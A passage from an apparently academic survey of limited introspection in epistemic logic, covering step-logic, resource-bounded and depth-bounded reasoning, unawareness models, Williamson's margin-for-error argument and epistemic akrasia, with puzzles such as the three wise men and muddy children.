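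Complete silence may be too extreme, since people often have some idea of whether they could work something out. Someone who has solved many similar puzzles can reasonably expect to solve the next one. But that expectation comes from experience with other puzzles, much as agent B predicted its answers from a log. The 2026 logic has no way to represent this kind of evidence.

### What the logic leaves out

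The 2026 logic is propositional, so it cannot express "someone has the key" except by listing the candidates. The 2020 logic can, but it cannot express beliefs about beliefs. It also limits how many candidates the agent may consider, to k + 1 at level k. Suppose an agent learns that Ann or Ben has the key, and that Ann or Ben has the map. At level 1, the agent believes that someone has the key and believes that someone has the map. It does not believe the conjunction of the two, because it would have to consider four combinations and may consider only two.

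Lakemeyer and Levesque want to combine the two logics. An agent could then believe at level 1 that a particular person has the key, while recognising that at level 0 it believed only that someone had it. They leave open whether the reasoning would still be tractable.

The logic also describes only one agent, so it cannot represent the three wise men and their reasoning about one another.

Finally, the KB has to be objective, although queries may mention beliefs at any level. This excludes the patient whose only premise is ¬Bp → p, along with the cases in which an agent has several acceptable sets of beliefs or none. It also excludes the default about Tweety, which Lakemeyer and Levesque acknowledge is a good reason to let a KB mention beliefs. Limiting the default's condition to "I do not believe at level 3 that Tweety cannot fly" would make it easy to check, as a limit of a hundred steps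 did, but the default would still apply if the agent later found at level 5 that Tweety cannot fly.

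## Introspection that takes time, effort or depth

In the logic of belief levels, once Zoe has reasoned enough to believe that there is a dog, she also believes that she believes it, and so on for every further layer, without any more reasoning. In other logics, introspection is something the agent has to do, and it uses up time, mental resources or a limited capacity for nested thoughts.

### A clock and a look at the previous step

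Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis developed step-logic, later renamed active logic, for agents whose situation changes while they reason. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, complain that most models of limited reasoners still describe a final set of conclusions, just a smaller one than an ideal agent's. Konolige's deduction model is one of their examples. In step-logic the agent has a finite set of beliefs at each step, and its rules produce the next set from that one:

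- **Clock:** At step i, the agent believes Now(i), "it is now step i".
- **Observation:** New information enters as a belief.
- **Modus ponens:** If the agent has φ and φ → ψ at step i, it has ψ at step i + 1.
- **Negative introspection:** If φ occurs inside one of the agent's beliefs at step i but is not itself a belief, then at step i + 1 the agent believes ¬K(i, φ), "I did not believe φ at step i".
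- **Contradiction:** If the agent has both φ and ¬φ at step i, it notes this at step i + 1.
- **Inheritance:** Beliefs carry over to the next step, except for the time and for pairs that the agent has noted as contradictory.

Negative introspection has to be delayed by one step, because an agent that added ¬K(i, φ) to its beliefs at step i would be changing the set it was trying to describe. Under the rule, the agent instead checks the previous step's belief set, which is already complete. A full report of what the agent lacked would also have to mention infinitely many sentences, so the rule covers only sentences that occur inside existing beliefs. Unlike an ideal agent, this one therefore only has to search a finite list. *A Preliminary Excursion into Step logics* had already given this finite search as a reason for keeping the belief set finite.

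The time stamp would also have kept Bolander's robot from believing Moore's sentence. If the robot had stored "at step 5 I did not know where the striped block was", that sentence would have stayed true after its camera supplied the block's position, and the robot could have kept it as a record.

A conclusion drawn from such a record can still be false. One example is the man who reasons that he would know if he had an older brother. Let b be "I have an older brother" and p be "my parents had a son before me". His premise is that if it is now step x and he did not believe b at step x − 1, then b is false. Suppose he also starts out believing p and p → b, but has not yet inferred b from them.

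| Step | New beliefs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, p → b, and the premise about brothers | Given |
| 2 | b, and ¬K(1, b) | Modus ponens, and introspection on step 1 |
| 3 | ¬b | The premise about brothers, applied to Now(2) and ¬K(1, b) |
| 4 | "At step 3 I had both b and ¬b" | The contradiction rule |
| 5 | b | Modus ponens again |

After step 4 the man inherits neither b nor ¬b. He derives b again because he still has p and p → b. He does not derive ¬b again, because that would require ¬K(3, b), and he did believe b at step 3. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence, but here the agent draws only finitely many conclusions per step, so it has time to respond.

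Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues, in *Active Logics*, admit that this example works out partly by luck. If an agent believes q, q → r and q → ¬r, it derives the contradiction again at every step under the same rules. To fix this, they have the agent label each belief with the beliefs used to derive it, and stop trusting any that led to a contradiction. They prove that once observations stop coming in, such an agent eventually has no direct contradictions left. Searching the labels at every step could take a lot of computation when derivations are long.

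The wording of the premise about brothers also matters. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis consider the logically equivalent version "if it is now step x, then if I did not believe b at step x − 1, b is false". From this and Now(2), the man derives "if I did not believe b at step 1, b is false". That sentence doesn't mention the current time, so he inherits it indefinitely and keeps deriving ¬b from it, even after he learns that he has a brother. They call this a dangling time parameter, and in 1990 they had no general solution.

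### The three wise men

The puzzle of the three wise men shows why an agent might need to know when it lacks a belief. In Konolige's version, the wise men admit their ignorance in turn, but in the version Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues use, nobody speaks until one of them has the answer. The men sit in a column with a black or white card behind each, and they know that at least one card is white. The third man, at the back, can see the other two cards, the second can see only the first man's, and the first can see none. Each must announce the colour of his own card as soon as he knows it. After several minutes of silence, the first man says his card is white.

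Elgot-Drapkin (1991), in *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem*, objects that earlier formal treatments ignored the time the three wise men take to think. A man's silence is evidence that he does not know the colour of his card only if he has had time to work it out. Her logic represents the first man's reasoning. He starts at step 1 with sixteen premises, including that the second man knows the third can use modus ponens, and that anyone who knows his card is white says so one step later. He concludes nothing of interest until step 5.

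| Step | What the first man concludes |
|---|---|
| 5 | At step 4, I did not know of any announcement by the third man at step 3. |
| 6 | The third man made no announcement at step 3. |
| 7 | The second man knew this at step 4. |
| 8 | At step 5, the second man knew that the third had not known his own colour at step 2. |
| 9 | At step 6, the second man knew that the third had not seen two black cards. |
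| 10 | At step 7, the second man knew that his card and mine were not both black. |
| 11 | At step 8, the second man knew that if mine was black, his was white. |
| 12 | If he knew at step 8 that mine was black, he knew at step 9 that his was white. At step 11, I did not know of any announcement by him at step 10. |
| 13 | The second man made no announcement at step 10. |
| 14 | He did not know at step 9 that his card was white. |
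| 15 | He did not know at step 8 that mine was black. |
| 16 | My card is not black. |
| 17 | My card is white. |

The first man introspects at steps 5 and 12, each time checking which announcements he had heard of one step earlier. The argument depends on the dates in these conclusions. Nobody has spoken by step 5, but only the third man's silence is informative so far, because the second man could not have known his own card's colour before step 9. If the first man's card were black and he treated the second man's early silence as evidence, he would wrongly conclude that his card was white.

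He could make the same mistake if the second man were slower than he assumed, since the solution depends on all three thinking at the same speed. The solution also gives him very detailed premises, and Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues concede that one of these premises may credit the second man with too much knowledge that he ought to deduce for himself.

In step-logic, introspection takes time like any other reasoning. *Stop the World! I Want to Think!* describes someone who pauses halfway through a problem to see how far she has got, and who has to allow for the seconds this takes when she decides whether to go on. But a step takes one tick of the clock however many conclusions the agent draws in it, and there is always another step, so step-logic delays introspection but never forces it to stop. The published rules leave out positive introspection, but with a rule for it an agent could keep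 adding layers of "I believed that I believed" for as long as the clock ran.

### Paying for each act of introspection

Solaki, in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents*, gives the agent a budget that runs out. Her models contain both possible and impossible worlds. An impossible world is a list of sentences that count as true there. The list can leave out consequences of the sentences on it, but it cannot contain both a sentence and its negation. The agent knows φ if φ is true at every accessible world of either kind. If the agent knows p and p → q but has not worked out q, then some accessible impossible world has p and p → q on its list but not q.

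When the agent applies an inference rule, it adds the conclusion to the list at every accessible world whose list contains the premises. If the conclusion contradicts something already on a world's list, that world stops being accessible. An introspective rule works the same way, but its premise is ψ and its conclusion is Kψ, "I know ψ". An agent that knows p can apply this rule to come to know that it knows p, and apply it again to come to know that it knows that it knows p.

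Each rule uses a certain amount of the agent's cognitive capacity every time the agent applies it. Capacity can have several components, such as time and memory, and the agent must have enough of each. The rule must also be available to the agent. In Solaki's example, Alice looks at two cards that each have a number on one side and a colour on the other. She knows that any card with an even number is red on the other side. The first card shows an 8, so she can infer by modus ponens that its other side is red. The second shows brown, but to infer that its number is not even, she needs modus tollens, the inference from φ → ψ and ¬ψ to ¬φ.

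Solaki does not assign numbers. Suppose Alice has 12 units of time and 7 of memory. Modus ponens costs 2 of time and 1 of memory, modus tollens 4 and 3, and each use of an introspective rule 3 and 2. Here are two ways she could spend her budget, with the time and memory left after each action:

| Action | If she reflects on the first card | If she moves on to the second card |
|---|---|---|
| First | Modus ponens: the first card is red (10, 6) | Modus ponens: the first card is red (10, 6) |
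| Second | Introspection: she knows that she knows this (7, 4) | Modus tollens: the second number is not even (6, 3) |
| Third | Introspection: a further layer (4, 2) | Introspection: she knows that she knows the first card is red (3, 1) |
| Fourth | Introspection: a further layer (1, 0) | None: introspection needs 2 units of memory |

If the agent reflects on the first card, she gets three layers of self-knowledge and then has to stop. By the end of the third action, she can no longer use modus tollens because she has too little memory, though she has enough time. She knows that the first card is red but doesn't know everything about her knowledge of it, and reflecting on one card can leave her ignorant about the other.

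The budget is realistic in some ways. For example, when Alice tries to apply a rule, she uses the same amount of capacity whether or not the attempt produces anything new. It is less realistic that she can learn a new rule without using any capacity. The logic also has no way to restore her capacity, so it describes a single bout of thinking rather than a day with breaks.

### A limit on nested thoughts

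In Solaki's model, the agent uses up resources with each layer it adds. Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded epistemic logic*, instead limit how many layers an agent can think about. The depth of a sentence is the largest number of knowledge operators nested within one another. "There is a hen" has depth 0, "Zoe knows there is a hen" has depth 1, and "the neighbour knows that Zoe knows there is a hen" has depth 2. An agent knows φ only if φ is true at every accessible world and the agent's own depth is at least that of φ. An agent of depth 0 can therefore know facts about the yard but nothing about what anyone knows, including itself.

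The introspection axioms now have conditions. They concern a formula φ of depth n and an agent of depth at least n + 1. If the agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not. If it does know φ, it knows "if my depth is at least n, I know φ". The second axiom needs the condition inside the quotation because agents in this logic may be uncertain about their own depth, and an agent that knows its depth can drop the condition.

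Taking in a public announcement of depth n also uses up n of the hearer's depth. Arthaud and Rinard apply this to the muddy children puzzle. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone wants to wash. After k − 1 rounds in which nobody moves, all the muddy children realise that they are muddy.

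Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal are all muddy, and Ann assumes that she is clean. Ben would then see mud only on Cal, and could reason that if he were clean too, Cal would see no mud and know at once that he was the muddy one. Cal does not know, so Ben would conclude that he was muddy himself. But Ben does not know either, so Ann must be muddy. Arthaud and Rinard simplify the exchange: Cal says he does not know that he is muddy, and then Ben says the same about himself. Each statement has depth 1, so Ann uses up a total depth of 2.

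They prove that a child cannot solve the puzzle with k muddy children unless it has a depth of at least k − 1 and knows that it does. If Ann has depth 2 but thinks it might be only 1, she cannot be sure that she has taken in both statements, so she cannot be sure whether she is muddy. They also prove that it is enough for Ann to know that she has depth 2, that Ben has at least depth 1, and that Ben knows Cal has at least depth 0. The same holds for any k, with the required depth falling by one for each further child in the chain. The condition they prove necessary for the other children is slightly weaker than the one they prove sufficient.

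### Amnesia and knowledge leakage

Two simpler treatments of announcements give wrong results. One reduces every agent's depth, even if the agent cannot take in the announcement. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have depths 2, 1 and 0. When Cal says he does not know that he is muddy, his depth falls to −1, and from then on he knows nothing, not even that the others have mud on their foreheads. Arthaud and Rinard call this amnesia.

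The other treatment changes only what the sufficiently deep agents know, but it lets shallower agents see the results, which causes knowledge leakage. Suppose somebody announces "Ben knows that Cal does not know he is muddy", which has depth 2. Ann understands this and works out that she is muddy. Ben cannot understand it, because his depth is 1, yet in the updated model he knows that Ann knows she is muddy.

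Arthaud and Rinard avoid both defects by keeping two versions of each world where the announcement is true, one before it is made and one after. An agent too shallow for the announcement cannot tell the two apart. Cal therefore keeps the knowledge he had about the others' foreheads, and Ben remains unsure what Ann has learned. As a side effect, Cal, who has depth 0, cannot tell whether he has made his own statement. A series of announcements can also make the model grow exponentially. Checking whether a sentence is true in the model is NP-hard, while both simpler treatments allow this in polynomial time.

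### What each limit leaves unlimited

The three approaches give different answers even in a simple case. Suppose Zoe starts with p and p → q and can use modus ponens.

| | Step-logic | Solaki | Arthaud and Rinard |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does she have q? | One step later | Once she has paid for modus ponens | Immediately |
| When does she have "I have q"? | A step after that, given a rule for positive introspection | Once she has also paid for introspection | Immediately, if she knows she has depth 1 or more |
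| What stops her adding layers? | Only the time available | An empty budget | Her depth |

An agent in Arthaud and Rinard's logic is still logically omniscient up to its depth. A child of depth 0 knows every theorem of propositional logic, and everything about the mud that follows from what it knows, as long as the conclusion doesn't mention anyone's knowledge. The depth limit therefore doesn't help to model agent B, with its chain of a thousand conditionals. It suits a different failure, in which someone has plenty of time to think but still loses track of who knows what about whom.

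Limiting the agent's depth also doesn't make it easier to decide whether a sentence in the logic can be true. With two or more agents, this problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for agents of unlimited depth.

### Where do the numbers come from?

A modeller can get almost any behaviour by choosing the costs and depths, so a critic could call them arbitrary. Solaki replies that her limit is "cognitively informed and not arbitrarily fixed". She cites experiments by Johnson-Laird, Byrne and Schaeken and by Rips as evidence that people find modus tollens harder than modus ponens. People also do badly on the Wason selection task, a card puzzle like Alice's that requires both inferences. This evidence supports giving modus tollens a higher cost than modus ponens, but it doesn't show how much higher. Solaki leaves the choice of values to further work, though those values determine how many layers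 of self-knowledge Alice gets.

The evidence about introspection itself is more indirect. Arthaud and Rinard support the view that humans handle only limited nesting by citing research on how people reason about one another, including in a coordination game. Their logic then applies the same depth limit to thoughts about other people's knowledge and to thoughts about one's own. The two limits could well differ, because following what one person thinks about another requires distinguishing between several people, while thinking about one's own beliefs does not.

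In *Memory, Reason, and Time*, Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis (1991) describe a program that reasoned with a small short-term memory. It introspected by searching that memory, and new items pushed out old ones. They varied the memory's size and found that eight items was the smallest that worked across several kinds of task, and that larger sizes had no advantage. They note that this is surprisingly close to the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. The comparison is loose, since one of the program's formulas need not correspond to one item in a person's memory, but they did not choose the number to fit the human data.

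The muddy-children results show how much depth a task needs, so they do not depend on choosing a number. In this logic, a child who works out that she is one of four muddy children has a depth of at least 3. A child who fails may also have that depth but be unsure of it, or doubt that the others can follow the argument.

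## Agents that cannot fully tell what they know: unawareness and inexact discrimination

Zoe could have worked out that there was a dog by thinking longer about what her neighbour told her. But more thinking does not help someone who lacks a concept needed for a belief, or who cannot tell apart two slightly different situations. Such a person can fail to know what she knows even if she draws every conclusion that follows from her beliefs.

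### Awareness as a second condition for belief

When the economist Oliver Hart signed a contract to have a house built, it never occurred to him that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. He did not know about the regulations, so negative introspection implies that he knew he did not know about them, which seems absurd. Zoe, by contrast, has no view about whether there is a dog, but she can say so if asked.

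Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Their awareness function assigns to each world the set of sentences that the agent is aware of there. The agent explicitly believes φ if it implicitly believes φ and is also aware of φ:

explicit belief in φ = Bφ ∧ Aφ,

where B now stands for implicit belief and Aφ means that φ is in the agent's awareness set.

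A modeller can put any sentences in an agent's awareness set. If the set contains only sentences that the agent can evaluate within a minute, the model represents a shortage of time. To represent missing concepts, the modeller can choose some atomic sentences and include every sentence built from them. Let h be "the house will be finished by June" and r "the city forbids the driveway". Suppose that the man's awareness set contains exactly the sentences built from h, that it is the same at every world he considers possible, and that his implicit beliefs satisfy KD45. Then he still has positive introspection. He also has negative introspection about sentences he is aware of, so if he has no view about h, he explicitly believes that he has none. But he has no explicit belief about r, or about whether he believes r. No amount of reasoning would give him one, because he can reason only with sentences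 built from h.

### The impossibility theorem

Economists usually describe knowledge with events rather than sentences. An event E is a subset of Ω, the set of all states of the world, and K(E) is the set of states where the agent knows E. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) added an operator U, where U(E) is the set of states where the agent is unaware of E.

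They introduce the problem with a story about Sherlock Holmes and Watson. If a man breaks into the house, the dog barks, and if a strange dog gets in, the cat howls. On a silent night Holmes infers that there is no intruder. Watson hears the same silence but misses its significance, so he still considers all three states possible: a human intruder (a), a canine intruder (b) and no intruder (c). In a and b he hears the animal and knows what has happened.

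In state c, Watson does not know that there is a human intruder. He does not know that he lacks this knowledge either, because for all he can tell the state is a, where he would have it. He has no positive knowledge about a human intruder at any level, which looks like unawareness. But the event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is true only in c, and Watson never knows that the state is c. Because this holds in every state, he knows that he does not know the event, so by the same test he strangely counts as aware of his own unawareness. Dekel and colleagues accept that Watson might know there is something he is unaware of, but not that he could be aware of exactly what it is.

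They propose three axioms for unawareness:

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | Whoever is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it |
| KU introspection | KU(E) = ∅ | Nobody knows, of a specific event, that they are unaware of it |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ UU(E) | Whoever is unaware of E is unaware of being unaware of it |

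Watson violates the third condition. The theorem shows that any agent who satisfies all three conditions and always knows Ω is aware of everything. Knowing Ω means knowing what is true in every state, such as that there either is or is not an intruder. Economists call the requirement that an agent always knows Ω "necessitation", and every model with arrows between worlds satisfies it.

1. Suppose the agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection, it is unaware of U(E).
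2. By plausibility, it does not know that it does not know U(E). In symbols, it does not know the event ¬KU(E).
3. By KU introspection, the agent never knows U(E). So ¬KU(E) contains every state, which makes it the same event as Ω.
4. The agent therefore does not know Ω, which contradicts necessitation.

Giving up necessitation is not enough to model unawareness, because most models also assume monotonicity, the principle that whoever knows an event knows everything it implies. Every event implies Ω, so an agent that does not know Ω knows nothing, even if it is unaware of only a single regulation.

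Without necessitation or monotonicity, the three axioms allow partial unawareness. But Dekel and colleagues add a weaker requirement, that an agent aware of E knows obvious tautologies about E, such as "if E, then E". In a state space all tautologies are the same event, Ω, so an agent that is aware of any event knows Ω. By the proof above, an agent that is unaware of some event does not know Ω, so it must be unaware of every event.

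### Models that allow unawareness

The last argument treats "if h, then h" and "if r, then r" as the same event. Dekel and colleagues trace the difficulty to two assumptions behind standard models. The first, called event sufficiency, is that whether an agent knows or is aware of a sentence depends only on the states where the sentence is true. The second is that every sentence is either true or false in every state, including states that exist only in the agent's mind.

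Event sufficiency fails in awareness logic. The two tautologies are true at the same worlds, but the man explicitly believes only the one about h. He satisfies sentence versions of all three axioms and of the weaker requirement about tautologies, and he can still know a lot about his house. But the modeller has to supply the list of concepts separately, because the worlds do not determine it.

Dekel and colleagues find it at least as natural to give up the other assumption, that standard states describe the world both for the analyst and for the agent. If the man has never thought of the regulation, statements about it should be neither true nor false in the states he considers possible.

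*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a model of this kind with a separate state space for each vocabulary. For the man and his house, a rich space has four states, one for each combination of h and r, and a poorer space has two, which specify only whether h is true. The actual state is in the rich space, but the states he considers possible are all in the poorer one. The negation of an event about r contains only states that specify whether r is true. So in step 3 of the proof, ¬KU(E) no longer contains every state, and the contradiction does not follow. The model can also represent several people, so a builder who knows the regulation can know that his client is unaware of it.

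Rathke (2023, *On the state-space model of unawareness*) prefers to keep the standard state space and revise necessitation, on the grounds that anyone with non-trivial unawareness violates necessitation anyway. But the argument from monotonicity does not use necessitation, so anyone who revises it must also explain how an unaware agent knows anything.

An agent can also be aware of an object of a certain kind without knowing that she is. In an example from *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (Naumov and Pavlova, 2025), Ann sees an unmarked police car and doesn't recognize it as one, so she is aware of a police car but doesn't know it.

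### Knowing that one does not know everything

Most people assume that there are possibilities they have never thought of, though they cannot name them. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, argues that a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything. The argument assumes only that whatever the agent knows is true and that her knowledge is monotonic, meaning that if she knows one event, she knows any event it implies. Rathke represents the agent's lack of knowledge by ¬KΩ, the set of states where she does not know Ω, the set of all states. If she knew ¬KΩ, it would be true, so she would not know Ω. But ¬KΩ implies Ω, so by monotonicity she would also know Ω, a contradiction. She therefore never knows ¬KΩ. She may later learn that she did not know Ω before, but the same argument then applies to her new knowledge.

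This result is narrower than its title suggests. With monotonicity, an agent who does not know Ω knows nothing, so the result rules out only her knowing that she currently knows nothing at all. Ordinary modesty is still possible, since Zoe can know that she does not know whether there is a dog and infer that she does not know everything. The belief that there are possibilities one has never thought of is harder to represent, because it is about possibilities in general and not any particular event. Like the belief that "some of my beliefs are false", it requires a richer language.

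An agent can also discover that its model was incomplete when it had not suspected this. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents that assign probabilities to different causal models, which describe how some variables affect others. In its example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. People breed cobras for the money, some of the snakes escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. The governor's original models cannot explain this, so he must adopt one to which he had given probability 0.

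To represent this change, Halpern and colleagues specify in advance what the agent would believe after any observation, including those it considers impossible. They treat these conditional beliefs as the analyst's description of the agent, so the agent need not anticipate its own reaction. Before the snakes multiply, the model does not represent the governor as suspecting that he has missed something. Some agents never discover that they have missed something. In the same paper, an imaginary tribe prays every morning to make the sun rise, and because it never skips a day, its experience always fits its beliefs.

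### A margin for error

Timothy Williamson's argument against positive introspection concerns people who have all the relevant concepts but cannot make fine distinctions. In his example, Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree and can tell only roughly how tall it is. Suppose the height is a whole number of feet from 0 to 100, and Magoo cannot rule out any height within 5 feet of the true one. He then knows a claim only if it is true at every height he cannot rule out.

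| Claim | True heights at which it holds |
|---|---|
| The tree is below 60 feet | 0 to 59 |
| Magoo knows that it is below 60 | 0 to 54 |
| He knows that he knows this | 0 to 49 |
| He knows that he knows that he knows this | 0 to 44 |
| He knows that he does not know that it is below 60 | 60 to 100 |

If the tree is 52 feet tall, Magoo knows that it is below 60. But he cannot rule out that it is 57 feet tall, in which case he would not know that it is below 60, so he does not know that he knows. He knows that the tree is below 60 only if it is under 55 feet, and this limit drops by 5 feet with each further layer of knowledge, so even at a height of 0 he has only eleven layers. Negative introspection also fails, because when the tree is 55 to 59 feet tall, he does not know that it is below 60 and does not know that he lacks this knowledge.

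One arrow runs from 50 to 55 and another from 55 to 60, but none runs from 50 to 60, so the arrows are not transitive. The model makes Magoo logically omniscient, so thinking harder would not help him. Better eyesight would help only partly. With a margin of 1 foot, he would know that the tree is below 60 feet at heights up to 58 feet, but he would know that he knows it only up to 57.

The model assumes the margin and derives the failure of introspection from it. Williamson also argues that anyone who knows about his own margin has to give up positive introspection. Suppose the tree is 50 feet tall, and Magoo knows that whenever he knows it is shorter than some height, it is more than 5 feet shorter than that height.

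1. Magoo knows that the tree is below 60 feet.
2. By positive introspection, he knows that he knows this.
3. From his knowledge of the margin, he infers that the tree is below 55 feet, and so comes to know it.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3, he comes to know that it is below 50 feet.

But the tree is not below 50 feet, and nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson concludes that step 2 fails.

The same argument applies to an agent that judges its own confidence. Suppose a program's confidence in an answer runs from 0 to 100, it can judge this confidence only to within 5, and it should ask for help whenever the figure is below 60. At 57 it should ask but does not know that it should. At 52 it knows that its confidence is below 60, but does not know that it knows. If its designer made it confirm that it knows that it knows before asking, it would ask less often, only at 49 or below. The problem arises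 only if the program has to estimate its confidence. If it stores the figure and can read it exactly, the margin of error is 0 and we can safely assume positive introspection.

### Replies to the margin argument

Williamson extends the argument to mental states and concludes that almost no condition is luminous, where a condition is luminous if, whenever it obtains, one is in a position to know that it does. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, replies that the argument assumes there can be a radical mismatch between a condition and one's beliefs about it, even under ideal reflection. This assumption is reasonable for beliefs about a tree, but someone who thinks that feeling cold depends partly on how one judges one's own state would reject it in that case. Berker's reply does not apply to the program if a separate process estimates the program's confidence, because that estimate can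 be wrong however carefully the program reflects.

Another objection is that inexact knowledge does not always have a margin. The usual reason for expecting one is that a belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been false. Mahtani points out in *Williamson on inexact knowledge* (2008) that this reasoning fails when the quantity could not easily have been different. Suppose someone glances at an ancient temple with 58 columns and judges that there are fewer than 60. Her eyesight is inexact, but the temple could not easily have had two more columns, so her belief could not easily have been false.

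Even if perception has a margin, step 4 may apply it to the wrong kind of knowledge. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, object that Williamson conflates different forms of knowledge. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, similarly argues that a margin applies only to what a person learns from one inexact observation. Magoo learns by looking that the tree is below 60 feet, but he infers that it is below 55. The margin does not apply to what he inferred, so he cannot repeat the argument.

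This avoids the contradiction, but one round of inference can still give Magoo too much knowledge. If the tree is 50 feet tall, looking at it leaves open every height from 45 to 55 feet. If he knew that these were exactly the heights left open, and that his margin was 5 feet, he could work out that the tree was 50 feet tall. A defender of this reply therefore has to limit what Magoo knows about his own observation, even if they keep positive introspection for knowledge as a whole.

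The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco defend positive introspection by comparing a knower to a measuring instrument. A gauge carries the information that p if, under normal conditions, it would show its present reading only if p were true. If a gauge reads 54 and is never wrong by more than 5 under normal conditions, it carries the information that the value is below 60. It carries that information whenever it reads 54 under normal conditions, so by the same definition it also carries the information that it carries that information. If knowledge works like this, whoever knows p also knows that they know it.

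The main difference from Magoo's model is that the range is centred on the reading, not the true value. If the gauge reads 54 and the true value is 59, the agent still knows that the value is below 60. Williamson would object that this belief is too close to being wrong, since an error of 6 would have made it false. Stalnaker and Greco need to treat an error of 6 as abnormal, even though it is only slightly larger than the error of 5 they accept. Their account suits an agent whose reading guides its beliefs directly, but the problem would return if the agent also had to estimate the reading.

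Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow rely on transparency, the idea that Zoe can find out whether she knows that there is a hen by considering whether there is one. If she does know it, this method takes her from something she knows to the true conclusion that she knows it. Knowing p therefore puts her in a position to know that she knows it, though she still has to take the step. Das and Salow argue that this works even if knowledge depends on facts about her reliability that she cannot check. The method's weakness is that it would also lead someone who believes p without knowing it to conclude that she knows it. If Magoo believes that the tree is below 60 feet both when it is 54 feet tall, where he knows it, and when it is 55, where he does not, he will conclude in both cases that he knows it. Williamson can reply that a method that would go wrong if the tree were a foot taller does not give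 Magoo knowledge at 54 that he knows.

### A logic that excludes only some mistakes

At 52 feet, Magoo does not know that he knows the tree is below 60. But he does not think that he lacks this knowledge, so he has made no mistake about himself. David Israel, in an appendix to Robert Moore's 1985 report, proposed a logic of belief that excludes one kind of mistake without requiring introspection. He rejects both introspection axioms, remarking that Freud should have taught us that "we don't always know our own minds". In their place he adds one principle to axiom K:

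Bp → ¬B¬Bp,

or "whoever believes p does not believe that they do not believe p". This is enough to exclude belief in G. E. Moore's sentence without relying on positive introspection. Axiom D follows too, so beliefs are still consistent.

In the model, every world w must have an arrow to some world v whose arrows lead only to worlds that w also has arrows to. Magoo's model of knowledge meets this condition because every height has an arrow to itself.

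Israel also rejects positive introspection for knowledge, partly because he thinks it helps sceptics. If a person who knows p always knew that she knows it, she could know p only if she also knew that every possibility that would prevent her from knowing it was false. People can almost never rule out so much, so they would know almost nothing.

Under the principle for belief, an agent cannot deny having a belief that it has, but it can credit itself with one that it lacks. Kate, whose therapist wrongly convinced her that she resents her mother, makes this second kind of error, though about resentment rather than belief. Unlike agents with stable sets, Israel's agents need not believe "if I believe p, then p" for every p. He considers this an advantage, since sensible people think that some of their beliefs are false.

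Some limited agents violate even this weak principle. Suppose a program counts as believing an answer when its confidence in that answer is at least 80. If its confidence is 82 but it estimates that confidence as 78, it believes the answer and also believes that it doesn't believe it. Konolige's agent with an incomplete self-model can make the same mistake. An inexact agent satisfies Israel's principle if it withholds judgement in borderline cases, but may violate it if it guesses.

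### Believing what one judges to be unsupported

An agent can also be right about what it believes but doubt whether it should believe it. In epistemic akrasia, named after the Greek word for weakness of will, an agent believes p while also believing that its evidence does not justify believing p. This differs from believing G. E. Moore's sentence, because the agent does not deny that it believes p. The axioms of KD45 allow epistemic akrasia.

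Suppose Zoe correctly infers from what her neighbour told her that there is a dog. A reliable doctor then warns her that her medicine makes people reason badly without noticing, though in fact the medicine has not affected her. The neighbour's statements are first-order evidence about whether there is a dog, and the warning is higher-order evidence about whether her reasoning was sound. If Zoe accepts the warning but still believes that there is a dog, she is akratic.

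Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes three views of what Zoe should do. On defeat views, which David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz defend, the warning removes her justification even though it is misleading, so she should give up her belief about the dog. Otherwise she could conclude that her evidence happened to be misleading this time, and could dismiss any warning by relying on the conclusion it called into question. Michael Titelbaum agrees that akrasia is irrational but thinks Zoe should reject the warning's conclusion, because nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. On level-splitting views, which Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson defend, she can rationally keep both beliefs, because the neighbour's statements justify one and the doctor's warning justifies the other.

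Lasonen-Aarnio still criticises Zoe, because reliable warnings are usually right and a person who tends to ignore them will keep many bad conclusions. Ignoring only the misleading warnings would be even better than heeding them all, but people normally cannot do that, since they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice.

Agolli argues that an artificial agent might have this ability. Its process for choosing which conclusions to keep could use an internal signal of whether the reasoning was sound, while its process for assessing whether conclusions are justified had no access to that signal. In his example, an agent receives warnings about 1,000 conclusions, 100 from sound reasoning and 900 from unsound reasoning. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping an unsound one, and scores nothing for giving up a conclusion. The signal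 is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones. The agent's self-assessment relies on a different check.

| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Keep those with the signal, unless the self-assessment rejects them | 38 | 1 | 37 |

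Under the third policy, the agent keeps 101 conclusions that it judges unjustified, and 57 of them are sound. The agent's self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, yet using it as a veto lowers the score. The veto changes the outcome only when the self-assessment and the signal disagree, and the signal is right in most of those cases. High overall accuracy is therefore not enough to justify using the self-assessment as a veto.

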